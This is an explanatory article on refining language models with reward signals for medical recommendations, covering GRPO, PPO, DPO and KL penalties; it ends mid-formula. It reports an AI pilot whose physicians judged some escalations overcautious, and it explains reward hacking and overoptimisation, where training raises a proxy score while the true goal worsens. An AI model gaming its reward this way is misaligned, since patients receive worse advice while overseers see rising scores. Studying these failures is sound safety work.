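# Refining pre-trained models with reward signals for high-stakes recommendations: methods, risks and evaluation

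## What reward-based refinement is and what makes a recommendation high-stakes

Reward-based refinement is further training for a language model that can already write and answer questions. The model produces several answers to one question. A program, a person or a second model scores each answer, and the training software then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers classify the method as reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Developers first used it to make chat assistants follow instructions, then to improve models at mathematics and programming. They now also apply it to models that recommend diagnoses and treatments, where a wrong answer can harm a patient.

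Nobody has a program that can check whether a patient should stay on a drug the way a program can check a sum, so the developer has to score something else and hope that it tracks the right answer.

### Three stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to trillions of tokens, and from it the model learns language, a great many facts and some ability to reason. The result is called the base model. For medical use, developers sometimes continue this stage on clinical text. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such model, EHR-R1, whose developers used 3.5 million patient records that follow people over time. However, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement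 Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that predicting the next token favours probable text over correct text. A base model given a request for more tablets will therefore continue it the way such documents usually continue.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers supplied by people or stronger models. This teaches it to answer a question instead of extending it, and what format and tone to use. It can also teach good judgement, if the examples contain enough of it. But the training still works token by token and doesn't measure whether the answer as a whole would help anyone.

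Reward-based training needs prompts and a way of scoring answers, but no example answers, because the model writes its own. That lets a developer train for qualities that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. However, it can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the model's own answers. Verma (2026) titles one chapter of *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". If a model never proposes a kidney test before renewing a drug, for example, the training cannot reinforce that step.

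The three stages use very different amounts of data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for a fairly small open model: 7.1 trillion tokens for pre-training, about 2.9 million example answers, and 29,800 prompts for the reward stage. Before the reward stage, the team also trained the model's preferences directly on 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The reward stage produced roughly 700,000 attempts from its prompts, because the team ran 1,400 training steps and sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts in every step.

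### A repeat prescription

A repeat prescription is a medicine that a patient receives for long-term use, normally without regular review in a consultation. Most patients on medication in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) get it this way, according to *Repeat prescribing of medications*. In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic handle some repeat prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system may not start a drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and in the pilot's first phase a practitioner must authorise every request. The pilot illustrates the decision in practice but is not evidence about reward training.

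A model that handles prescription renewals might be able to approve, change or refuse a request. Suppose a 74-year-old asks for another 90 days of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, and the last kidney test on record is 14 months old. The model might approve with probability 0.7, change the dose with probability 0.1 and refuse until a blood test is done with probability 0.2. The policy is the rule that assigns these probabilities in every situation. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from the policy, including both the reasoning and the decision. Eight rollouts for this patient might contain six approvals and two refusals, and training would shift the probabilities of approval and refusal according to how those eight scored.

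The goal is for the patient to stay well on the right medicine. This can't be measured directly during training, so the developer picks a number to maximise instead, called the proxy reward. A natural choice is to give the model one point whenever its decision matches the one made by the patient's own doctor. If doctors approve nine requests in ten, a policy that approves every request without using the patient's record scores an average of 0.9 points per request.

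A coarse proxy can hide many of a model's errors. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a language model review the medicines of 277 patients and an experienced clinician grade the output. The model and the clinician agreed on whether a patient had any problem that needed action in 95.7% of cases. But the model's full review was correct in only 46.9% of cases, meaning that it either found every problem and proposed the right remedy or correctly recommended no action. A developer who rewarded only the yes-or-no judgement would have concluded that the model needed little further improvement.

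OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of a proxy going wrong, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The aim of the game, as people understand it, is to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that points would reflect progress. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. This is called reward hacking, which happens when behaviour that does not serve the intended goal raises the proxy reward. Researchers have since given formal accounts of when it occurs. The problem was easy to see on screen in CoastRunners, but it may not be visible in a prescription renewal,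 because a bad renewal can read exactly like a good one.

### What separates a high-stakes recommendation from an ordinary one

When a service recommends a bad film, the viewer wastes about two hours, which is roughly as bad as missing a good one. The viewer knows by the end of the film whether the suggestion was good, and the service can try something different on a million people the next day. Almost none of this is true of the ramipril request, and each difference makes the reward harder to write.

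**The costs are unequal.** An unnecessary referral to a doctor costs some minutes and perhaps a delay. A renewal that misses a dangerous interaction can put someone in hospital. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports both kinds of disagreement from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and in 9% of those the reviewing physician wanted more information first. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who found 31% of these escalations overcautious. Multiply out, and about 9 requests in 100 were needless escalations while 6 or 7 were renewals that the physician was not ready to sign. A reward for agreeing with the physician would therefore penalise this system more for its caution than for its haste. The state wants the opposite, at least for now: it called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome". (The sample was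 small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions; the state has started an independent review.)

The obvious fix is to weight the two errors differently, but somebody has to choose the weights. If missing a dangerous case is as bad as making 50 needless referrals, the model should refer whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, about 2%. If it is as bad as making 10, the threshold is 1 in 11, about 9%. A clinic using the lower threshold could refer many more patients, and doctors may well disagree about which threshold to use.

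**Severe cases are rare.** A 2012 study of British general practice, which *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* cites, found a clinically important error in one prescription item in 20 and a serious error in one in 550. If dangerous requests were as common as those serious errors, a reward stage with 29,800 prompts, the number Liu and colleagues used, would contain about 54 of them. A policy that got every one wrong would lose less than 0.2% of its average score. Severe cases are also scarce in testing. Of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues found, a clinician judged that 92% would have caused no harm or mild harm, and that only one could have caused severe harm. In that case, the advice was to stop the heart drug verapamil at once, without recognising that it was controlling the patient's heart rate. One case is not much to train on or to estimate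 a rate from. A developer can oversample risky patients, as Normand's team did for its test, but the patient mix will then differ from the one in the clinic.

**Outcomes arrive late or never.** The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated therapy "for months or years". That is too long to wait for a training signal. Other outcomes never appear in the record, such as a stroke that was prevented. Even when an outcome is recorded, it is hard to tell which decision caused it, a problem reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment. If a patient renews one drug in January, starts another at a different clinic in February and falls in March, it is unclear which decision to penalize.

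So developers look for an earlier signal, but that signal may be worthless. Normand and colleagues checked whether they could use coded health records to identify which medication reviews had uncovered a real problem. The patient's medication changed within three months in 30.8% of cases where the review was coded as finding an issue and 30.2% of cases where it was coded as finding none, so they turned to a clinician instead.

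**Nobody can try out the risky options on people.** Reward training needs bad attempts as well as good ones, because it learns from the differences in their scores. The boat could crash any number of times. A model can also write eight different decisions about one ramipril request, but the patient can live through only one of them, and no ethics board would let the training software choose it at random from a list that includes dangerous ones. The other seven have no outcome, so whoever writes the reward has to guess what would have followed, by judging the text, simulating the patient or looking up similar patients whose doctors decided differently.

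**The user often cannot check the advice.** The model in the NHS study told one reviewer that Monomil XL contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. It described the same product as a calcium channel blocker in another case and as an opioid in a third. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, which is none of these. A pharmacist would catch these mistakes, but most patients would not, so if the reward is patient satisfaction, a confident mistake receives the same reward as a correct answer.

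Expert scorers help, but seeing the model's output may bias them. The NHS clinician could see the output while grading each case. The team ran the model ten times per patient to measure how often it contradicted itself, and calculated from this that agreement should have reached about 87.8%. The observed agreement was 95.7%, and the team interprets the gap as a minimum estimate of how far the output pulled the clinician's judgement towards it. Expert review may also not remain in place everywhere. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that the state has added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

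### Where the score can come from

A video game comes with a score, but Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that healthcare has no natural one. They consider reward design, more than the algorithms, to be the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data. Developers have four main sources of reward signals.

- **Checkable results:** a program compares the answer with a known correct one, or runs the decision in a simulator and scores what happens.
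- **Checklists:** for open-ended medical questions, which lack cheap checks of that kind, projects such as *ConRub-Med* (2026) draw up a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have a language model mark the answer against it.
- **Human approval:** people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its predictions become the reward, a procedure that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out as the standard one for language models.
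- **Past records:** the developer scores the model against what practitioners actually did, as *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) does with the decisions in real patients' files.

Most of the published evidence on all four is medical. Errors in law and finance can also be serious, but medicine has an unusually large supply of the records, exams and expert graders this research needs. The NHS study drew its patients from a database of 2.1 million adults. Medical licensing exams come with answer keys. Physicians are used to grading one another's work, and 262 of them contributed to the grading of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations.

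That supply also shapes what researchers study. Normand and colleagues cite a review which found that only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data. Most of the rest relied on exam-style questions or invented patients. Reward training has likewise concentrated on diagnosis, where developers can more often establish the right answer. Treatment is harder to score because several plans may be defensible for the same patient.

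## How the training step moves a model towards higher-reward recommendations

The training software uses the score, whatever its source, to make small changes to the policy's probabilities, then repeats the cycle with the updated policy, often hundreds of times.

Consider a hypothetical group of patients whose messages look alike to the model. The base model recommends home care to 60% of them, a same-day visit to 30% and emergency care to 10%. The average reward is 0.2 for home care, 0.8 for a same-day visit and 0.5 for emergency care. The emergency figure averages over patients who badly needed an ambulance and patients who didn't, because the model cannot tell them apart. Before training, the policy's average reward is 0.41 (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5).

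### One update, worked through

The software first samples several rollouts for one prompt. Suppose it samples four, and two recommend home care, one recommends a same-day visit and one recommends emergency care. For simplicity, assume each rollout receives the average reward for its action, so the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5.

A raw score is not enough to decide whether an answer should become more or less likely. A score of 0.5 is good if the alternatives earn 0.2 and poor if they earn 0.8. So the software computes an advantage, which is the amount by which a rollout beat expectations for that prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind most of the experiments below, takes the expectation from the group itself:

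advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.425 and the standard deviation 0.249. Each home-care rollout therefore gets −0.90, the same-day visit +1.51 and emergency care +0.30.

Next, the software adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To do this, it differentiates only the log-probability of the answer and multiplies the result by the advantage, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) call the log-derivative trick in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. Because this method needs no formula linking the text to the reward, a doctor's opinion or a simulator's output can serve as the reward.

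If the policy were only a table of three probabilities, one deliberately large step would move them from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 41%, 47% and 12%. Real steps are much smaller, and they change weights that the model also uses for other patients. When each answer gets only one score, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a wrong reasoning step.

If a second same-day visit replaces one of the home-care rollouts, the group mean rises to 0.575 and the emergency rollout's advantage becomes −0.30. The training step now makes the emergency recommendation less likely, even though its score hasn't changed. As training makes same-day visits more common, groups like this one become typical.

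### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

Left to run, these updates would end with a same-day visit for everyone in the group. Developers who want to stop short of that add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given change. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the penalty as a way to stop the model from producing gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward.

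The software can charge the penalty to each rollout by subtracting β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) from its reward. Training has nothing left to improve once every action earns the same amount after the charge, since no action then has an advantage over another. Setting that amount equal across actions and rearranging gives the optimum:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

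Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three recommendations, this gives:

| Recommendation | Average reward | Starting probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 0.2 | 60% | 47% | 8% |
| Same-day visit | 0.8 | 30% | 43% | 85% |
| Emergency care | 0.5 | 10% | 11% | 6% |

In the β = 0.2 column, all three options have the same reward, 0.59, after subtracting the penalty. For a same-day visit, the penalty is 0.2 × log(85 ÷ 30), or 0.21. The model now recommends home care less often, so the penalty is negative and subtracting it adds 0.39 to the reward. For emergency care, it adds 0.09.

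The policy's average reward rises from 0.41 to 0.49 at β = 1 and to 0.73 at β = 0.2. The stronger optimisation therefore achieves a higher reward, but it also makes emergency advice rarer than it was at the start, even though that advice earns more than the starting average. This happens because, as β falls, an action gains share only while its reward exceeds the policy's current average, and the average overtakes the reward for emergency advice at 0.5. The emergency share peaks at about 10.5%, near β = 0.87, and drops below its original 10% once β is under about 0.43.

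The optimiser has worked correctly. If the patients really are indistinguishable and the rewards are right, more same-day visits are an improvement. But if the 0.5 understates the harm to the patient who needed the ambulance, the change may make the recommendations worse.

The effect of β depends on the reward scale, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. With β = 1, multiplying every reward by five produces the right-hand column. A developer who copies β from another project but not the reward scale may get a very different policy.

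### What PPO, GRPO and DPO each need

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the older method. It trains a second network, called a value network, to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will earn, and uses those predictions to estimate an advantage for each token. It also limits how far one round of training can move the model. The software divides a token's new probability by its probability at the time of sampling, multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and stops counting improvement once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. A good token can therefore become about 20% more likely before the incentive to push it further disappears for that round. Each round centres the band on the current policy's probabilities, so many small changes can add up to a very large one. The KL penalty, by contrast, always measures change from the starting model.

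GRPO replaces the value network with a baseline computed from several sampled answers per prompt, as in the worked example. This saves memory, but if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs neither a value network nor new rollouts. It needs a file of answer pairs in which somebody has marked the better one, and a copy of the starting model. It works by reading the optimum formula backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Comparing two answers cancels the constant. In the β = 0.2 column, the log-ratios for a same-day visit and home care differ by 3.0, and 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, exactly the gap between rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. DPO passes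 this implied gap through a logistic curve to get the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer (0.6 gives 65%). It then adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer])

where σ is the logistic curve. Developers who train a separate reward model on comparisons commonly use the same curve. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal, DPO has matched or beaten PPO on tasks such as summarisation, with much less machinery. Its weakness is that the pairs are fixed. If the changing policy begins to give a new kind of bad advice, no pair in the file may cover it.

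Among methods that sample from the model during training, the choice of algorithm seems to matter little. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model separately with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. All six raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%.

### Why training cannot reinforce an action that never appears

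The formula for the optimum multiplies each action's starting probability, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely if ever assign an answer a probability of exactly zero. But if an action is missing from the samples, like the kidney test that a model never proposes, the training step has no advantage to reinforce for that action.

When the model recommends emergency care 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight rollouts contain no emergency recommendation. That share rises to 59% at 6.3%, the rate reached under β = 0.2, and would be 92% at 1%. As the recommendation gets rarer, there are fewer groups in which the reward can raise its probability. Raising the emergency reward from 0.5 to 5 has no effect on a group that contains no emergency recommendation.

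An unsampled action can still gain probability when training penalises the sampled ones. Suppose every rollout recommends home care, the reward penalises all of them, and home care drops from 60% to 40%. In a simple table of probabilities, the other two actions would share the freed 20 points in their existing ratio of three to one, raising same-day visits to 45% and emergency care to 15%. Standard GRPO would not produce this shift, because the scores are all equal. Even in the simple table, the penalty does not direct the freed probability towards emergency care in particular. If training had penalised same-day visits instead, most of the freed probability would have gone to home care.

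If an action is missing from the model's samples, a developer who wants the model to recommend it has to get it into the samples first, for instance by fine-tuning the model on examples that contain it. The evidence on rewarding final decisions includes a failed attempt to add a missing emergency action.

### Does the training add skill?

This suggests that reward training concentrates a model's output on answers it could already give. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether it does more than that, mostly in relation to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training on results that can be checked. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, because a program can check thousands of answers in those fields.

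The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which is what a patient who asks once would experience. Pass@256 is closer to a measure of whether the model can find the answer at all.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with reward-trained versions of the same models. On held-out problems from the Omni-MATH collection, GRPO raised one 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 training steps and to 28.3% after 450. Over the same run, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23 that its base model could solve. The team concluded that the training makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrows the range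 of problems they can solve. On the easier MATH500 set, however, all six algorithms finished slightly above the base model at pass@256, although a longer GRPO run ended below it. A small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, might be expected to preserve this range, but it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. It sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, and the model solved all 29.

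One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. If a base model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem with an integer answer, some will reach the right number through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if a second language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The advantage was hard to see on easier sets, and there was none on Minerva, a set with many physics problems.

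A reward that checks only the final answer could also improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, rollouts with sound reasoning will have positive advantages on average, even though nobody inspects the reasoning. This fails when a model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers, in which case training reinforces the habit.

This objection has some merit, but it probably doesn't overturn the original result. Yue's team had also worried about guessing, and they read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems the models could solve. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered. In addition, Wen's team used a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, to judge the reasoning, although they checked some of its judgments by hand.

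Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that breadth falls but dispute what the fall means. If one rollout in eight solves a problem, and that reflects the model's true success rate, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Further training on the problem therefore can't raise pass@256 and can only concentrate the model on solutions it already favours. Most updates in an ordinary run are of this kind. In their own run, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The gain is too small to justify the loss, much of which can be avoided by stopping early.

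They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on these problems only penalizes wrong answers, so the improvement must come from freed probability, as described above.

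Whether these newly solved problems show new skill depends on how one defines new skill, because 256 failures do not prove that the chance of success was zero. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Researchers cannot use ordinary models to settle whether reward training adds abilities that pre-training did not, because nobody knows exactly what the pre-training text contained. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoids this problem by using very small models (100 million parameters) pre-trained on synthetic arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reward training never improved pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, within that range. Reward training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model still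 solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems of more than 10 operations. The gains vanished when the training problems were too far beyond the model's range.

A second experiment by the same team is more relevant to rare medical presentations. The team varied the share of pre-training data that placed the arithmetic in a particular kind of story. When that share was zero or 0.1%, reward training failed to carry the skill over to those stories, but at 1% it succeeded. These percentages come from tiny models and invented stories, so they should not be applied to hospitals. But the result suggests that reward training alone may not be enough to teach a model about a condition that is almost absent from its pre-training text.

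*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same dependence with strategies. Models that had learnt to reason only forwards or only backwards hit a ceiling of roughly 50–60% on harder problems, while those that had seen both methods did better because reward training could select the one that suited each problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training does create new abilities, but by joining sub-tasks that the model can already solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages took a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often cannot succeed unless the base model already gives the desired answers reasonable probability.

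Studies of models' internal activity have not settled the question. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints and found no change in how its internal activity encoded arithmetic errors. They take this as support for sharpening. However, their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reward training, so they never measured the model before that training, and their reported rise in pass@256 amounts to about 3 problems out of 128. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour.

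On balance, the evidence suggests that reward training mostly makes a model give its better answers more reliably. It can also help the model solve new problems by combining steps it already knows, if the training problems are hard but not impossible for it. Long runs tend to reduce the model's breadth. The largest model in the Yue, Wen and Chen experiments had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't establish a limit for the leading laboratories' bigger models and longer runs.

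The loss of breadth also occurs in diagnosis, where it may matter more than in mathematics because several conditions can fit the same symptoms. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of symptoms with lists of plausible diagnoses. After ordinary training for a single answer, the model was right 50% of the time, but only 62% of the diagnoses in three independent samples were distinct. Training it to list three diagnoses made them all distinct and raised the score for correct diagnoses per set from 0.62 to 0.79, but first-choice accuracy fell to 42%. Prompting the single-answer model for three diagnoses also lowered its first-choice accuracy to 42%, so the change of reward does not seem to have caused the fall. The prompted model's set scored only 0.67.

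### What the model forgets

A hospital that refines a model for triage would not want it to lose what it knew about drug interactions. Reward training compares well with supervised fine-tuning at preserving existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried both methods with dozens of settings, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. With GRPO, the reward-based method, performance on the old tasks barely changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning it fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses on the old tasks.

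The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, yet the models stayed close to where they had started. The team's explanation is that the model learns from its own samples, which are answers it was already fairly likely to give, while supervised examples can move it in any direction. To test this, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Reward training that ignored wrong answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, and a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers rather than on penalties for wrong ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion. It also found that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting if the developer regenerates the examples from the current model at every pass through the data, which takes less compute than reward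 training.

A model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured only on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. A developer who cannot test every old skill could use this to estimate forgetting. The fit was much tighter in a toy image-recognition task (R² = 0.96) than in the language models (0.71), and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the toy figure. Low forgetting is not unique to reinforcement learning, since supervised fine-tuning in the toy task caused even less forgetting when the labels were chosen to keep KL as small as possible.

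For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, training ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. If a same-day visit and emergency care both counted as right for the patients above, and home care as wrong, 60/30/10 would become 0/75/25, keeping the three-to-one ratio between the two right answers. Real runs may not preserve that ratio. Chen and colleagues describe a cycle in which the more likely of two right answers appears in more samples, receives more reinforcement and gradually crowds out the other. The tests of forgetting would not necessarily detect this, because they measured average scores on general benchmarks, and a model's average score can stay the same when it stops giving a rare answer.

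## Why a reward and the goal it stands for come apart under optimisation

Training favours the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the score is wrong. Suppose the proxy reward equals an answer's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected true value of only 2. Large errors are exactly as common as large true values here, so on average each supplies half of an exceptional score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both means at zero it is

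expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the error had a variance of 3, the same score of 4 would correspond to a true value of 1.

Errors of this kind lead the developer to overestimate the improvement from optimisation, but they don't make optimisation harmful. If training raises the score from 4 to 6, the expected true value still rises from 2 to 3. Better measurement reduces the overestimate. If four raters with independent errors score each answer, the variance of their average error is 0.25, and an average score of 4 has an expected true value of 3.2 rather than 2.

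### A harm that the reward leaves out

Adding raters does not help if they all overlook the same thing. Suppose a model recommends the dose of a painkiller on a scale from 0 to 5. The reward measures pain relief perfectly, at one point per unit of dose. The drug also causes kidney damage equal to dose² ÷ 4 points, which the reward leaves out, so the true value is dose − dose² ÷ 4. As the dose increases from 0 to 5, the reward keeps rising, but the true value peaks at 1 at a dose of 2, falls to 0 at a dose of 4 and reaches −1.25 at a dose of 5.

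Between 0 and 2, this reward ranks every pair of doses correctly. A developer who checked it only on these cautious doses would find nothing wrong, but training would then push the dose to 5. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which the reward mixes true acceptability with a feature that raters happen to favour. The reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers.

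A reward can sometimes leave out things that matter and still be safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. But a reward that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything left out is together worth no more than the least valuable thing the reward counts. Medical rewards often won't meet this condition, because one severe harm can outweigh everything else in an answer.

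### What "unhackable" means, and why it is so rare

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) formally defines when optimising one reward can lower another. Two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise the first reward and lower the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A developer could optimise an unhackable proxy by any method, for any length of time, and an increase in the proxy would never come with a decrease in the true reward.

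Their main theorem shows that this is almost never available. On any set of policies that allows small adjustments to the probabilities in every direction, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

The triage example from the previous section shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the true values are 0.2 for home care, 0.5 for emergency care and 0.8 for a same-day visit, and the proxy differs only in scoring emergency care at 0.7. The proxy still puts the three recommendations in the correct order. A policy that recommends a same-day visit 60% of the time and home care otherwise averages 0.56 on both rewards. A policy that always recommends emergency care averages 0.7 on the proxy but only 0.5 on the true reward. The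 emergency policy is therefore better according to the proxy, but the mixed policy is better according to the true reward.

However, fully optimising this proxy would still lead to a same-day visit for everyone, which is the right answer. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every route training might take, but does not establish how often hacking happens. It also has exceptions for finite sets of policies. If a hospital is only choosing between five frozen models, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward, although the hospital's own proxy may not be one.

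The theorem does not strictly cover the policies a language model can reach, because a model has far fewer weights than there are possible conversations and so cannot adjust every probability separately. The rewards can still be hackable, because hackability requires only two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, and a language model could easily follow either of the two triage policies.

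### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the divergence in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimised a language model against each smaller model. As optimisation went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

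The team measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted two curves:

- **Best-of-n** (sample n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score): gold gain = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly it erodes. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. The team fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and the curve correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

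Independent normal errors like those in the opening example cannot produce this fall because, as the team points out, the true value always rises with the score under that model. Something else must be involved, such as errors with a different distribution or errors that depend on the answer.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. This result could depend on the training settings used.

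DPO-style methods train no separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao fitted to reinforcement learning results also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their question was how far a policy can safely move, given the amount of preference data behind its reward. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

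√min(log M, K)

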